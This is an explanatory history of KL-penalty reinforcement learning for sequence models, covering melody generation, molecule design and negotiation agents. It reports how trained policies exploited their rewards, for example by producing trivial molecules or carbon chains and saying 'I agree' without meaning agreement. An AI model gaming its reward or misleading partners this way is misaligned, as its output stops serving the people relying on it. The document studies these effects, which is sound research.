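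Fox and colleagues compared G-learning with other algorithms on an 8-by-8 grid in which moves sometimes slipped sideways, averaging results over 100 runs of 250,000 updates each. In both versions with noisy costs, G-learning produced less biased and more accurate estimates, and a better policy, than Q-learning and Ψ-learning. They had used five preliminary runs in each setting to choose how fast to weaken the penalty, which several of the other algorithms did not need. This tuning may have helped, but G-learning's advantage was clearer with noisy costs than with fixed ones, which fits the explanation based on noise.

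Another test had the agent walk along the edge of a cliff, with a cost of 1 for each step and 5 for a fall. Early in training, the G-learning agent favored paths away from the edge. Near the edge, a policy has to rule out downward moves, which takes it far from a uniform prior, while farther away it can safely move almost at random. The soft Bellman recursion adds up future KL penalties, so the penalty can change which states a policy visits as well as which actions it takes in them.

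The paper also explains why a fixed prior and a moving one lead to different learning rules. The update for Ψ subtracts the value of the whole state, $\bar\Psi(s)$, while the update for $G$ subtracts the old estimate for the particular action. $G$ therefore stays finite for every action. In Ψ-learning, the estimates for actions that look inferior keep falling, which makes early mistakes harder to correct. Jaques and colleagues later built deep-network versions of both algorithms.

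All of Fox and colleagues' experiments used a uniform prior. For a choice among $n$ actions, the divergence from such a prior is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\text{uniform})=\log n-H(\pi)$$

so the penalty is simply a reward for entropy. That is useful on a grid where nothing is known in advance, but in text generation it would favour random strings of words. The paper does suggest that a prior could hold softer knowledge, for example by making it unlikely, though not impossible, that the agent walks into a wall. A pretrained sequence model provides this kind of prior for text, with a low probability for an ungrammatical continuation and a higher one for a sensible continuation.

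Speech researchers were already using a KL penalty toward a network trained on human data. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2013) used one to adapt a recogniser to small amounts of new speech in *KL-Divergence Regularized Deep Neural Network Adaptation For Improved Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*. They used KL(original, adapted), the opposite direction from KL control. This is equivalent to supervised training on a mixture of the new labels and the original network's predictions, and it requires no reward or samples from the adapted network.

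## Sequence Tutor: a melody generator kept close to its training data, 2016 to 2017

Natasha Jaques spent the summer of 2016 as an intern with Magenta, a Google Brain team whose neural networks generated melodies one note at a time. The networks had much the same faults as the chatbots of that period. They got stuck on a single note, and their melodies wandered over longer stretches. Rules from a composition textbook could address both faults, but a network trained only to follow them might settle on a trivial melody and lose what it had learned from real songs. Jaques and her colleagues therefore rewarded the network both for following the rules and for choosing notes that were probable under its original, pretrained version.

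### From RL Tuner to Sequence Tutor

The team called the method RL Tuner and announced it in Magenta's *Tuning Recurrent Networks with Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post of 9 November 2016 that accompanied a paper by Jaques, Shixiang Gu, Richard Turner and Douglas Eck. Jaques, who wrote the post, first explains the method as Q-learning with a log-prior reward, then relates it to stochastic optimal control, the field to which KL control belongs. The log-prior reward lacks the entropy part of the KL penalty, and she writes that this led the group to implement Ψ-learning and G-learning as well. The group therefore seems to have started with the log-prior reward and added the KL penalty later, though it published both together.

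Over the next nine months, the emphasis shifted from the log-prior reward to KL control. The abstract of *Generating Music by Fine-Tuning Recurrent Neural Networks with Reinforcement Learning*, a related paper from the project, describes adding a "cross-entropy reward" to deep Q-learning, which is another name for the log-prior reward. *Tuning Recurrent Neural Networks with Reinforcement Learning*, an April workshop paper by Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017), still introduced the pretrained network as the source of part of the reward. The final version, Sequence Tutor, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in August 2017, with Dzmitry Bahdanau and José Miguel Hernández-Lobato as additional authors. Jaques and colleagues put "KL-control" in the title, added an experiment on molecules, and described the log-prior reward as the simplest and most naive way to use the prior.

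Jaques and colleagues acknowledge the influence of control theory in the 2017 paper. They cite Todorov, Kappen's group and Rawlik's group for KL control, and say they took particular inspiration from Ψ-learning and G-learning. They also thank Greg Wayne, Sergey Levine and Timothy Lillicrap for discussions of reinforcement learning and stochastic optimal control.

Magenta also used RL Tuner in a live demonstration at the 2016 NIPS machine-learning conference, where a person played a phrase and the system played a response. Jaques lists it on her website as the winner of the best demo award. The rewards differed somewhat from those in the papers and, according to the abstract of *Interactive musical improvisation with Magenta*, covered the desired genre, correct composition and how well the system predicted what its human partner was playing.

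### Rules that leave things out

The rules came from Robert Gauldin's *A Practical Approach to Eighteenth-Century Counterpoint*, with some additions of the group's own. A melody earned reward if it

- stayed in one key, and began with the tonic, the note that gives the key its name;
- moved by harmonious intervals, and followed a large leap with a movement back in the other direction;
- did not play one note more than four times in a row, unless it held the note or inserted a rest;
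- reached its highest and its lowest note only once;
- contained motifs, which the group defined as bars with at least three different notes, and repeated them later;
- had a low autocorrelation, meaning that it did not closely resemble itself when shifted by one, two or three beats.

Jaques and colleagues called these rules an incomplete measure of success. A melody can obey all of them and still be bad, and good melodies break some of them. They did not consider the songs sufficient either, because a network trained on them by maximum likelihood still produced melodies that repeated notes and wandered. They decided to have the network learn mostly from the songs and to use the reward only to correct certain properties. In MIXER and the dialogue model of Li and colleagues, by contrast, the reward represented the whole task.

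Magenta's second reason for keeping the prior was that the network might otherwise learn a simple composition that exploited the rewards. Researchers later associated this concern with the KL penalty. In the 2016 post, Magenta gave it one sentence and wrote much more about keeping what the network had learned from songs. The 2017 paper also stresses variety. Its abstract describes improving sequences while retaining both the information from the data and the diversity of the samples.

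Reward augmented maximum likelihood, which Norouzi and colleagues published in 2016, is another way to combine rewards with human examples. It trains a translation model by maximum likelihood on the reference translation and on slightly edited copies of it. Jaques and colleagues objected that this works only if a small edit to a human example produces another output with a high reward. Finding melodies that earned a high reward under their rules was the problem they were trying to solve.

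### Three copies of one network

Sequence Tutor began with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that can keep information over many steps. It had one layer of 100 cells and learned to predict the next event in single-voice melodies from 30,000 songs in MIDI, a format that stores notes instead of sound. Of the 38 possible events, one ended the current note, one continued the current note or rest, and the other 36 each started a note at a particular pitch. On melodies held back from training, the LSTM predicted the next event correctly 92% of the time, and the average log probability of the true event was about −0.25.

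Three networks then start as copies of this LSTM:

- The **Q-network** is the one that reward training changes. It takes the melody so far and gives a number for each possible next event.
- The **target network** supplies the estimates of future reward from which the Q-network learns. After each update, its weights move 1% of the way toward those of the Q-network. Without this delay, the Q-network would be chasing a target that jumped with every update.
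- The **Reward RNN** never changes. It is the prior, and it supplies $p(a\mid s)$, the probability of event $a$ after melody $s$ according to what the LSTM learned from songs.

The system stores its past choices and their rewards and trains on random batches of them, because successive notes of one melody resemble each other too closely to make good training batches. An earlier version of the policy produced most of the stored melodies. This is acceptable because all three learning rules that the group compared can learn from another policy's choices.

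### Three learning rules

Each rule moves the value the network assigns to an event toward a target that combines the reward $r$ for that event with the estimated value of what follows.

| Method | Target | Policy | Entropy part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with log-prior reward | $\log p(a\mid s)+\frac{r}{c}+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$ | the event with the highest $Q$ | no |
| Generalised Ψ-learning | $\log p(a\mid s)+\frac{r}{c}+\gamma\log\sum_{a'}e^{\Psi(s',a')}$ | $\propto e^{\Psi(s,a)}$ | yes |
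| G-learning | $\frac{r}{c}+\gamma\log\sum_{a'}p(a'\mid s')\,e^{G(s',a')}$ | $\propto p(a\mid s)\,e^{G(s,a)}$ | yes |

Here $s'$ is the melody with event $a$ added, $\gamma$ is the discount, and the estimates for $s'$ come from the target network.

Q-learning with a log-prior reward changes only the reward function, so it works with any existing Q-learning program. Its optimal policy always picks the same event after the same opening, which makes it poorly suited to composing melodies. Jaques and colleagues therefore generated melodies from the trained model by sampling each event with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$.

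Ψ-learning in its original form penalises divergence from the previous policy, and the generalised version replaces this with any fixed prior. The two are easy to connect. The current policy's log probability for an event is $\Psi(s,a)-\bar\Psi(s)$, where $\bar\Psi$ is the value of the whole state, as before. If the prior is the current policy, this expression takes the place of $\log p(a\mid s)$, and the difference between the target and the present estimate becomes

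$$\Psi(s,a)-\bar\Psi(s)+\tfrac{r}{c}+\gamma\bar\Psi(s')-\Psi(s,a)=\tfrac{r}{c}+\gamma\bar\Psi(s')-\bar\Psi(s)$$

which is the update that Rawlik and colleagues used. With the Reward RNN as prior, $\log p(a\mid s)$ instead stays in the target throughout training, so the pull toward the songs does not fade.

G-learning follows from generalised Ψ-learning by setting $\Psi(s,a)=\log p(a\mid s)+G(s,a)$. The network then learns only how the rules should change the prior, and the policy gets the prior's probabilities directly from the Reward RNN. Jaques and colleagues used a trained prior and a constant penalty, whereas Fox and colleagues had used a uniform prior and gradually weakened the penalty. Because the substitution is exact, Ψ-learning and G-learning have the same optimal policy, so any difference between their results must come from the learning process.

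### The constant c

All three rules divide the reward by a constant $c$. The objective behind Ψ-learning and G-learning, leaving aside the discount, is

$$\frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}[r]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi,p)$$

Multiplying the objective by $c$ gives the reward minus $c$ times the KL divergence, so $c$ is the penalty weight β. A large $c$ keeps the policy near the training songs, while a small $c$ gives the rules more weight. Jaques and colleagues confirmed that a larger $c$ gave melodies with a higher log probability under the prior. They reported results for $c=0.5$ because they thought those melodies sounded best.

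With $c=0.5$, each additional 0.5 of immediate reward multiplies the odds of an event by $e$. If the prior gives a probability of 0.9 to continuing as before and 0.01 to some new note, an extra reward of 2.25 for the new note makes the two equally likely. The penalty for excessive repetition was −100, which lowers the odds of a repeated note by a factor of $e^{200}$, or about $10^{87}$. No prior could noticeably offset that, so the penalty effectively banned excessive repetition.

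At the other extreme, a melody earned a reward of 3 for a unique highest or lowest note, given only at the end. The music experiment used a discount of $\gamma=0.5$, which halves a reward for every step between a choice and the reward. After division by $c$, the reward of 3 equals 6 nats for the final event but only 0.375 nats for a choice made four events earlier. Jaques and colleagues attributed the lack of improvement on these rules to the small reward. The discount probably contributed, since the highest note of a melody can come long before the end. The discount also fits poorly with the aim of giving melodies an overall structure, because a reward that arrives eight events later counts for less than half a percent of its full value.

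### What the melodies were like

The group generated 100,000 melodies from each model and counted how often they followed the rules.

| Property | Pretrained LSTM | Q | Ψ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in excessive repetitions | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes out of key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Autocorrelation at one beat | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.10 | 0.55 |
| Autocorrelation at two beats | 0.14 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.31 |
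| Leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Melodies starting on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Melodies with a unique highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |
| Melodies with a unique lowest note | 49.4% | 51.9% | 58.3% | 56.5% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Notes in a repeated motif | 0.007% | 0.11% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

Reward training removed the banned repetition entirely or almost entirely in all three models. It also produced many more motifs. The Q and Ψ models resolved more leaps than the LSTM. They also started on the tonic far more often, though still in fewer than a third of melodies. Repeated motifs became about 15 times as common in the Q model but still accounted for roughly one note in 900.

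All three models did worse than the LSTM on two rules. Fewer of their melodies had a unique highest note, and more of their notes were out of key. The LSTM's near-perfect score for key is less impressive than it looks, because a melody that mostly repeats one note has few chances to leave its key.

The pretrained LSTM predicted real melodies with 92% accuracy, but it fell into repetition when it had to continue its own output, scoring 63.3% on the repetition measure. This looks like the exposure bias that Ranzato and colleagues described. Because a KL penalty keeps the policy close to the pretrained network rather than to the songs themselves, it also tended to preserve the network's faults, and the reward had to be strong enough to overcome this effect.

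To find out whether the melodies sounded better, the group asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which of two melodies they preferred, and collected 192 ratings. Listeners preferred the melodies of each reward-trained model to those of the LSTM, and they preferred the Q and Ψ models to the G model. These differences were all statistically significant, but the difference between the Q and Ψ models was not.

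The preference over the LSTM is convincing, but the LSTM was a weak baseline. Jaques and colleagues described its melodies as usually dull and sometimes discordant, with frequent rests and the same note over and over. Almost any change that stopped the repetition might have pleased listeners. The group had also chosen $c$ by ear before the study and did not ask listeners to compare melodies made with different values.

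### How much did the prior contribute?

For comparison, Jaques and colleagues also trained a model on the rules alone, starting from the same pretrained weights but leaving $\log p(a\mid s)$ out of the reward. Every 100,000 training steps, they generated 100 melodies from each model and measured the average log probability of the events under the Reward RNN. The average fell to −3.65 for the rules-only model. The Q, Ψ and G models all stayed above that over 3 million steps, with G the highest.

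This experiment directly tested the claim that reward training overwrites a pretrained policy, and the result supported the claim in this setting. The model started from the LSTM's pretrained weights but still lost most of what the LSTM had learned about melodies.

With an average log probability of −3.65, the model had moved a long way from the songs but was probably still better than chance. Jaques and colleagues described the result as essentially a random policy because a probability of 0.026 is about one in 38, but this overstates the damage somewhat. A prior that made all 38 events equally likely would give each a log probability of −3.64. The Reward RNN made some events much more likely than others, so random choices would often land on events with very low probabilities. If it gave one event a probability of 0.92 and divided the rest equally among the other 37, random choices would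 average about −6.0.

Q-learning may also overwrite a policy more thoroughly than the policy-gradient methods that Jaques and colleagues criticised. If every melody earned the same reward, the average policy gradient would be zero and the pretrained policy would stay as it is. Q-learning, however, would train the network to give every event the same value. Sampling in proportion to $e^{Q}$ would then make all events equally likely, erasing the pretrained preferences. The experiment therefore shows that initialisation alone does not preserve pretrained behaviour over a long run of Q-learning, but not how quickly, if at all, MIXER or the dialogue model lost theirs.

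The comparison is weaker evidence that the prior made the music better. Three of the models received a reward for high log probability and one did not, so the three would be expected to score higher on it. Listeners never heard the model trained on rules alone, and the table of musical properties does not include it. The experiment shows that rules and prior together produced better melodies than the LSTM, but it does not show whether the rules alone would have done just as well.

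Log probability under the prior is also a doubtful measure of quality here. The G model had the highest log probability of the trained models but was the least popular. The LSTM strongly favoured repeated notes, so a model could raise its log probability by repeating notes as often as the rules allowed.

### Why G-learning did worse

The G model's results are puzzling because it has the same optimal policy as the Ψ model. Jaques and colleagues noted that the G model stayed closer to the prior and earned slightly less reward for following the rules. They suggested that this compromise could explain its musical results, and that the repeated notes in its melodies came from mixing the prior directly into the policy. Such repeats are compatible with both its high autocorrelation and its score of 0.03% for excessive repetition, which counts only runs of more than four notes.

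However, 28.7% of the G model's notes were out of key, compared with 0.1% for the LSTM and 0.6% for the Ψ model. If the G model were simply closer to the LSTM, its figure should lie between those two. It also resolved fewer leaps than either model and produced fewer melodies with a unique highest note. A more likely explanation is that the G-network's estimates were poor. The prior's contribution to the policy was exact, but errors in $G$ could still raise the probability of bad notes.

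The G model's starting point may have made learning harder. Ψ-learning turns its estimates into a policy the same way an LSTM turns its outputs into probabilities, by exponentiating and rescaling them, so the Ψ model starts exactly at the prior. The G model multiplies by the prior once more. If its network also started from the pretrained weights, as the description of the system implies, its first policy was proportional to $p^2$, which exaggerated the LSTM's preferences. Two notes with prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would have started at about 0.99 and 0.01. To start at the prior, the G-network would have had to output the same number for every event.

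Nobody in the project seems to have tested these explanations, so the results are not evidence against G-learning in general. But they show that two methods with the same objective can behave very differently after 3 million training steps.

### Did the entropy part matter?

The Q model matched the Ψ model on most rules and in the listener study, although its objective had no entropy term. The group did not use the deterministic policy that Q-learning recommends, and their sampling method restored most of the missing entropy. The result therefore doesn't show that a log-prior reward works as well as a full KL penalty.

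The three-output example with β = 1 involves only one choice, so each output's Q-value is its log prior plus its reward. A deterministic policy would always pick the third output, but sampling in proportion to $e^{Q}$ gives exactly the tilted distribution, which is the optimum under the full KL penalty.

With several choices in a row, the two methods differ only in how they value the future. In the version of the example where the second and third outputs share their opening token, Q-learning values that opening by its best continuation, at 1.61. Ψ-learning uses the soft maximum, which also counts the other continuation, and values the opening at 1.95. Sampling from the Q-values then chooses the shared opening 77% of the time, compared with 82% for Ψ-learning. After that token, both choose the third output with the same probability. A discount of 0.5, as in the music experiment, brings the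 two policies closer, and a discount of zero would make them identical.

The similar results of the Q and Ψ models are therefore unsurprising, and they are little evidence of what happens without the entropy term. Testing that would have required comparing Ψ-learning with a policy trained to maximise the log-prior reward and then used unchanged. The comparison matters more for policy-gradient methods, because the trained policy generates the output directly, with no separate sampling step to restore variety.

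The group also did not directly measure how much the 100,000 melodies from each model differed from one another, and none of the reported figures shows this. Autocorrelation only compares a melody with itself. The 2017 paper gives a good theoretical reason to expect more diverse samples from the full KL penalty, which rewards entropy, but its music experiment does not test that prediction.

### Melodies and molecules, not dialogue

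Later accounts often describe Sequence Tutor as work on dialogue. In his online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that researchers first applied this kind of KL penalty to dialogue agents, and cites the 2017 paper. In the slides for *Lecture 10* of the accompanying course, he labels the 2017 paper "dialogue agents" and a 2020 paper by Jaques and others "fine-tuning pretrained models".

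The 2017 paper's experiments cover only melodies and molecules. It mentions dialogue only when discussing earlier work, such as the chatbot of Li and colleagues, which tended to repeat itself. The labels on the slide would be more accurate if they were swapped, because Sequence Tutor already fine-tuned a pretrained model and the 2020 paper is about training dialogue agents offline. The mistake is understandable, since Jaques began applying KL control to dialogue in 2019.

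## Penalties toward a pretrained model in molecule design, 2016 to 2017

The second experiment in the Sequence Tutor paper applied the same method to molecules. Chemists can write a molecule as a line of text, so a network that composes melodies one note at a time can also propose drugs one character at a time. Software then scores each proposal for chemical properties. These scores take little computation and are easy to exploit, which makes molecule design a harder test of the KL penalty than music. In April 2017 a group at the drug company AstraZeneca released its own method for molecule design, with code called REINVENT, and the company still uses a later version.

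### Molecules as strings

The most common notation is SMILES. Letters stand for atoms, and hydrogens are usually left out. Lower-case letters mark atoms in aromatic rings such as benzene. Parentheses enclose a side branch, an equals sign marks a double bond, and matching digits mark the two atoms that join to close a ring. Amphetamine is `CC(N)Cc1ccccc1`, a chain of three carbons with a nitrogen on the second, ending in a ring of six aromatic carbons. Creatine is `CN(CC(=O)O)C(=N)N`.

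A string can look plausible and still fail to describe a molecule, for example because a ring never closes or an atom has too many bonds. A generator therefore must track digits and parentheses from many tokens earlier. Free software such as RDKit can check whether a string is valid, so validity is easy to include in a reward.

### Ammonia and carbon chains

Jaques and colleagues trained an LSTM on SMILES strings with the same settings they had used for melodies, and less than a third of its output was valid. They then wrote a reward for validity and three other properties. One was logP, which measures how much more readily a molecule dissolves in octanol, an oily alcohol, than in water. The others were estimates of how hard the molecule is to make and how much it resembles known drugs (QED). The reward also penalised carbon rings with more than six atoms.

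Jaques and colleagues trained the network by Ψ-learning with the full KL penalty, but it still exploited the reward. It repeatedly produced `N`, the SMILES for ammonia, and it wrote long chains of carbon atoms, which have an unrealistically high logP. They added two more penalties, one for strings shorter than any in the training data and one for runs of carbon longer than any in the training data.

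The KL penalty was probably too small for these outputs because it adds up over tokens. A one-letter molecule has very few tokens to penalise, and the prior assigns carbon a high probability nearly everywhere. A larger penalty weight might have ruled out both, but it would also have weakened the useful parts of the reward. With the extra rules in place and a weight of $c=2.85$, the group compared 100,000 strings from each model.

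| Average | Pretrained LSTM | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Valid strings | 30.3% | 35.8% |
| logP | 2.07 | 4.21 |
| QED (higher is more drug-like) | 0.678 | 0.417 |
| Penalty for difficult synthesis | −2.77 | −1.79 |
| Penalty for large rings | −0.096 | −0.001 |

The molecules became easier to make, but nearly two thirds of the strings were still invalid, and drug-likeness fell sharply even though the reward included it. Jaques and colleagues explained that simple strings are more likely to be valid and to score well on logP and ease of synthesis, and that carbon is likely under the prior. The trained model wrote strings like `SNCc1cccc1`, while the LSTM wrote `C(=O)c1ccc(S(=O)(=O)N(C)C)c(Cl)c1`. (As printed, the first has only five carbons in its aromatic ring, so a character is probably missing.)

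This explanation is incomplete for carbon. Without a reward, the best policy under a full KL penalty is the prior itself, which already has the right amount of carbon. The reward must have caused the shift, and the penalty was too weak to stop it. The experiment also had no model trained on the reward alone, so it does not show how much worse the molecules would have been without the penalty.

### REINVENT's augmented likelihood

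Olivecrona, Blaschke and colleagues (2017), in *Molecular De-Novo Design through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, started from a much stronger prior. Their recurrent network had three layers of 1,024 units and learned from 1.5 million molecules in ChEMBL, a public database. Before any reward training, 94% of the strings it generated were valid, so better pretraining raised validity far more than Sequence Tutor's reward had.

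They gave every string $x$ a score $S(x)$ between −1 and 1 and defined an augmented likelihood, which is the log probability under the prior $p$ plus a multiple of the score:

$$\log P_{\mathrm{aug}}(x)=\log p(x)+\sigma S(x)$$

Training then minimises the squared difference between this target and the policy's own log probability:

$$L(x)=\big[\log P_{\mathrm{aug}}(x)-\log\pi(x)\big]^2$$

Zero loss on every string would require $\pi(x)=p(x)\,e^{\sigma S(x)}$. This is the tilted distribution with reward $S$ and $\beta=1/\sigma$, but without dividing by the normalising constant $Z=\sum_x p(x)\,e^{\sigma S(x)}$. A policy's probabilities must sum to one, so the loss can be zero everywhere only if $Z=1$.

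In the earlier three-output example with β = 1, the targets are 0.60, 0.82 and 2.01, which add up to 3.42. The tilted distribution's probability for each output is the target divided by 3.42, so its loss on every output is $(\log 3.42)^2$, or about 1.51.

The missing constant turns out to make no difference to the average update. Olivecrona and colleagues computed the loss on batches of 128 strings that the current policy had just generated. With the samples held fixed, the average gradient is

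$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[\nabla L(x)]=-2\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\Big[\Big(\sigma S(x)-\log\frac{\pi(x)}{p(x)}\Big)\nabla\log\pi(x)\Big]$$

The inner bracket is the weighted score minus the log ratio between policy and prior. Gradient descent on this loss is therefore, on average, REINFORCE on the KL-control objective. Because the samples come from the current policy, including $\log Z$ in the bracket would only change the noise in the gradient, as a baseline does.

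In an appendix, Olivecrona and colleagues instead describe the method as REINFORCE with the reward $L(x)/\log\pi(x)$. This expression reproduces the value of the loss, but it gives a different gradient if the reward is held fixed, as REINFORCE normally requires. They cite none of the control-theory papers that Jaques and colleagues built on, so they seem to have arrived at KL control without intending to.

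### Avoiding sulphur

The first test was to generate molecules without sulphur. A valid string without sulphur scored 1, an invalid string 0, and a string with sulphur −1. Olivecrona and colleagues compared their method with REINFORCE on the score alone and with REINFORCE on $\log p(x)+\sigma S(x)$, which adds a log-prior term to the reward. All the models started from the prior and trained for 1,000 steps, and the group repeated the experiment three times.

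| | Prior | Augmented likelihood | Score only | Score and log prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid strings | 94% | 95% | 98% | 98% |
| Without sulphur | 66% | 98% | 98% | 92% |
| Molecular weight | 371 | 367 | 585 | 232 |
| Calculated logP | 3.36 | 3.37 | 11.3 | 3.05 |
| Rotatable bonds | 5.39 | 5.41 | 30.0 | 2.8 |
| Aromatic rings | 2.26 | 2.26 | 0.57 | 2.11 |

The model trained on the score alone started from a good prior but soon generated mostly `C`, since a chain of carbons is always valid and never contains sulphur. The log-prior reward stopped the carbon chains but led to small, simple molecules such as `Nc1ccccc1C(=O)Oc1ccccc1`, two benzene rings with a short link between them. Short strings score well on this reward because they have few tokens to lower their log probability. The augmented likelihood removed almost all the sulphur and left the other averages nearly unchanged. One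 sample from this model was `CC(=O)NCC1OC(=O)N2c3ccc(-c4cccnc4)cc3OCC12`.

This is close to the comparison missing from the melody experiment, because here the trained policies generated the strings directly. On average, the updates for the last two methods with access to the prior differ only in the entropy term and the step size. The method without the entropy term lost much of the prior's variety. Olivecrona and colleagues recognised this weakness and noted that the method depends on stopping training in time.

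The comparison is imperfect because the REINFORCE models used a lower learning rate and the log-prior reward makes updates noisier. At the start of training, the difference inside the augmented-likelihood loss is at most 2 in size, because $\sigma$ was 2, whereas even a familiar drug can have a log prior below −12. The group also tried adding an entropy term to the log-prior reward and found that it made more strings invalid. An entropy term with the right weight should have given the same average update as their own method, so they presumably used a different weight or form of entropy.

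### Celecoxib and the dopamine receptor

In the second task, the score measured similarity to Celecoxib, an anti-inflammatory drug. With $\sigma=15$, the policy began to generate Celecoxib itself after 100 steps and produced little else after 200. The drug's log probability under the prior was −12.7, so its target was $-12.7+15=2.3$. Training worked even though no policy can reach this target, which would require a probability of about 10.

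The group then removed Celecoxib and 1,803 similar molecules from the training data and trained a new prior, which lowered the drug's log probability to −19.2. The policy still found it, after 400 steps. By step 1,000, about a third of its output was Celecoxib and another third was a version without one methyl group. This version is less similar to the drug (0.87 on a scale to 1) but more likely under the prior, with a log probability of −15.2. The two molecules' targets are almost equal, at about −4.2 and −4.1, so the tilted distribution also predicts nearly equal shares. Both molecules were about 20 times as common as their targets imply. The policy thus matched the relative probabilities implied by the targets and scaled them to sum to one, as the gradient suggests.

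The third task was closer to real drug discovery. A classifier estimated whether each molecule would bind to the dopamine receptor DRD2, and the policy trained on its output with $\sigma=7$. Olivecrona and colleagues again used a prior trained without the known active molecules. The share of strings that the classifier considered active rose from 2% to 96%, though the policy could have achieved this by exploiting the classifier's mistakes. Stronger evidence came from a test set of experimentally confirmed active molecules that neither the prior nor the classifier had trained on. The policy generated 7% of them, against 0.3% for the prior. Nobody had tested the new molecules in a laboratory.

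### What REINVENT took from Sequence Tutor

Olivecrona and colleagues cite the 2016 version of Jaques and colleagues' work as the source of the prior likelihood in their formula and say they adopted a similar concept. They describe only the log-prior version, which they credit with reducing the risk of forgetting, and not the versions with a full KL penalty.

They also knew about the molecule experiment, and object that it needed hand-written rules against undesirable strings and still gave unrealistically simple molecules. They present their new loss as an attempt to solve both problems. In their conclusion they claim a significant improvement over the earlier method, Sequence Tutor, but they never ran it. Their log-prior comparison used REINFORCE instead of Q-learning and had no KL penalty. Since their own loss has the same optimum as a full KL penalty, the better molecules may come more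 from the stronger prior and the simpler tasks than from a different objective.

### REINVENT since 2017

*Generative Active Learning for Molecular Design with REINVENT* calls REINVENT 4 a de facto industry standard and reports that AstraZeneca uses it in most of its drug discovery programmes. Loeffler, He and colleagues (2024) kept the augmented likelihood and the squared loss in *Reinvent 4*, and they describe the prior as a regularisation term that keeps the molecules chemically plausible. *Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models* (2026) still uses the same sum of log prior and score.

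The prior can be a weak restraint. Scores in version 4 run from 0 to 1, and the standard $\sigma$ is 128, so a perfect score can multiply a molecule's odds by $e^{128}$, more than $10^{55}$. Loeffler and colleagues showed this by rewarding molecules of at least 1,500 daltons, far heavier than typical drugs. The policy learned to make them even though their log probability under the prior was below −75. When they reversed the reward after 500 rounds, the policy returned to small molecules within another 50.

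The program has also kept hand-written rules. Users can list unwanted chemical structures, and any molecule containing one scores zero. A diversity filter also gives a zero to molecules whose core structure has come up too often.

Version 4 can also train on high-scoring molecules from earlier rounds. The normalising constant then no longer cancels, because the current policy did not generate these samples. *Trajectory balance* (2022) uses a similar squared loss with a learned constant, and *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets* (2023) warns that a wrong estimate of the constant's logarithm can reverse the direction of an update. In molecule design, learning the constant has not brought a clear advantage. *Synthesizable Molecular Generation via Soft-constrained GFlowNets with Rich Chemical Priors* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares REINVENT with a method that learns the constant, giving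 both the same prior and the same penalty for molecules that are hard to make. REINVENT scored 0.830 and 0.964 on two tasks, while the other method scored 0.502 and 0.783. The second method roughly matched REINVENT when given an additional loss that taught it to avoid hard-to-make molecules. The methods differ in other ways, so the constant may not explain the gap.

Thomas, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE-ING Chemical Language Models for Drug Discovery*, tested log-prior rewards and KL penalties separately on 23 tasks. Adding the log prior to the reward raised the validity of the molecules by up to about 12% but lowered their diversity by up to 20%. A KL penalty raised validity by up to 18% and diversity by up to 12%. Both methods slightly reduced task scores. The result supports the argument for entropy, but the penalty was KL(prior, policy), the opposite direction from KL control,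 and it penalizes a loss of variety more heavily.

In the same benchmark, each model could evaluate only 10,000 molecules per task, less than a tenth of the number used in the sulphur experiment. Thomas and colleagues counted how many molecules passed chemical filters that were not part of the reward. Summed over the 23 tasks, REINVENT scored 14.70 out of a possible 23 and plain REINFORCE scored 14.34, so in short runs the pretrained starting point alone was almost as effective at keeping molecules within the filters. A version of REINVENT tuned for the benchmark raised the total score for its ten best molecules per task from 15.67 to 17.43, but its filter score fell to 7.00.

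## Language drift in agents rewarded for task success, 2017 to 2020

In the melody and molecule experiments, the reward scored the generated sequence itself. Other researchers in 2017 rewarded agents for what their messages achieved, such as a good bargain or a correct guess by a partner. This reward depends only on how the partner responds, so an agent can earn it without writing good English. If the partner is learning too, the two can learn to succeed with almost any string of words. The result is language drift, in which an agent pretrained on human language loses its grammar or its word meanings as it gets better at the task.

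A task reward does little to produce human language in agents that start without any. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017) reports that most languages invented by such agents earn near-perfect rewards but make no sense to people. Brandizzi's review of this field, called emergent communication, treats language drift as a problem for the branch that starts from human language instead (*Towards More Human-like AI Communication*, 2023).

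### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) asked pairs of people to negotiate in free text over how to divide five to seven objects (books, hats and balls). Each person had private values for the objects, which added up to 10. If their final decisions did not match, both scored zero. The group, most of them at Facebook's AI laboratory, collected 5,808 of these dialogues and trained a recurrent network to imitate them. The network wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so they trained it further with REINFORCE, rewarding it with the value of the objects it won.

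When Lewis and colleagues updated both agents in these practice negotiations, the agents diverged from human language. The researchers reported this in one sentence, with no examples or measurements. To guard against it, they kept the partner fixed as a copy of the imitation model, so that the learning agent still had to negotiate with a model trained on human English. They also made one supervised update on the human dialogues after every four reward updates, using a likelihood loss like the ones in translation and summarisation.

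The language stayed close to English. Perplexity on human messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86, and Lewis and colleagues pointed out that this could reflect a different bargaining strategy rather than worse English. The reward-trained agent beat the imitation model 7.1 points to 4.2. But against people it scored 4.3, lower than the imitation model's 4.7, because more people walked away without a deal. When negotiations ended in a deal, it scored slightly higher than the imitation model, 6.4 to 6.2.

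A version that also simulated the rest of the conversation before each message tended to open with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer. In the human dialogues, these phrases usually came near the end, and the partner rarely replied with new demands. Lewis and colleagues suggested that the agent had learned to predict acceptance after them. Its words were still ordinary English, but "I agree" no longer signalled agreement, which frustrated human partners.

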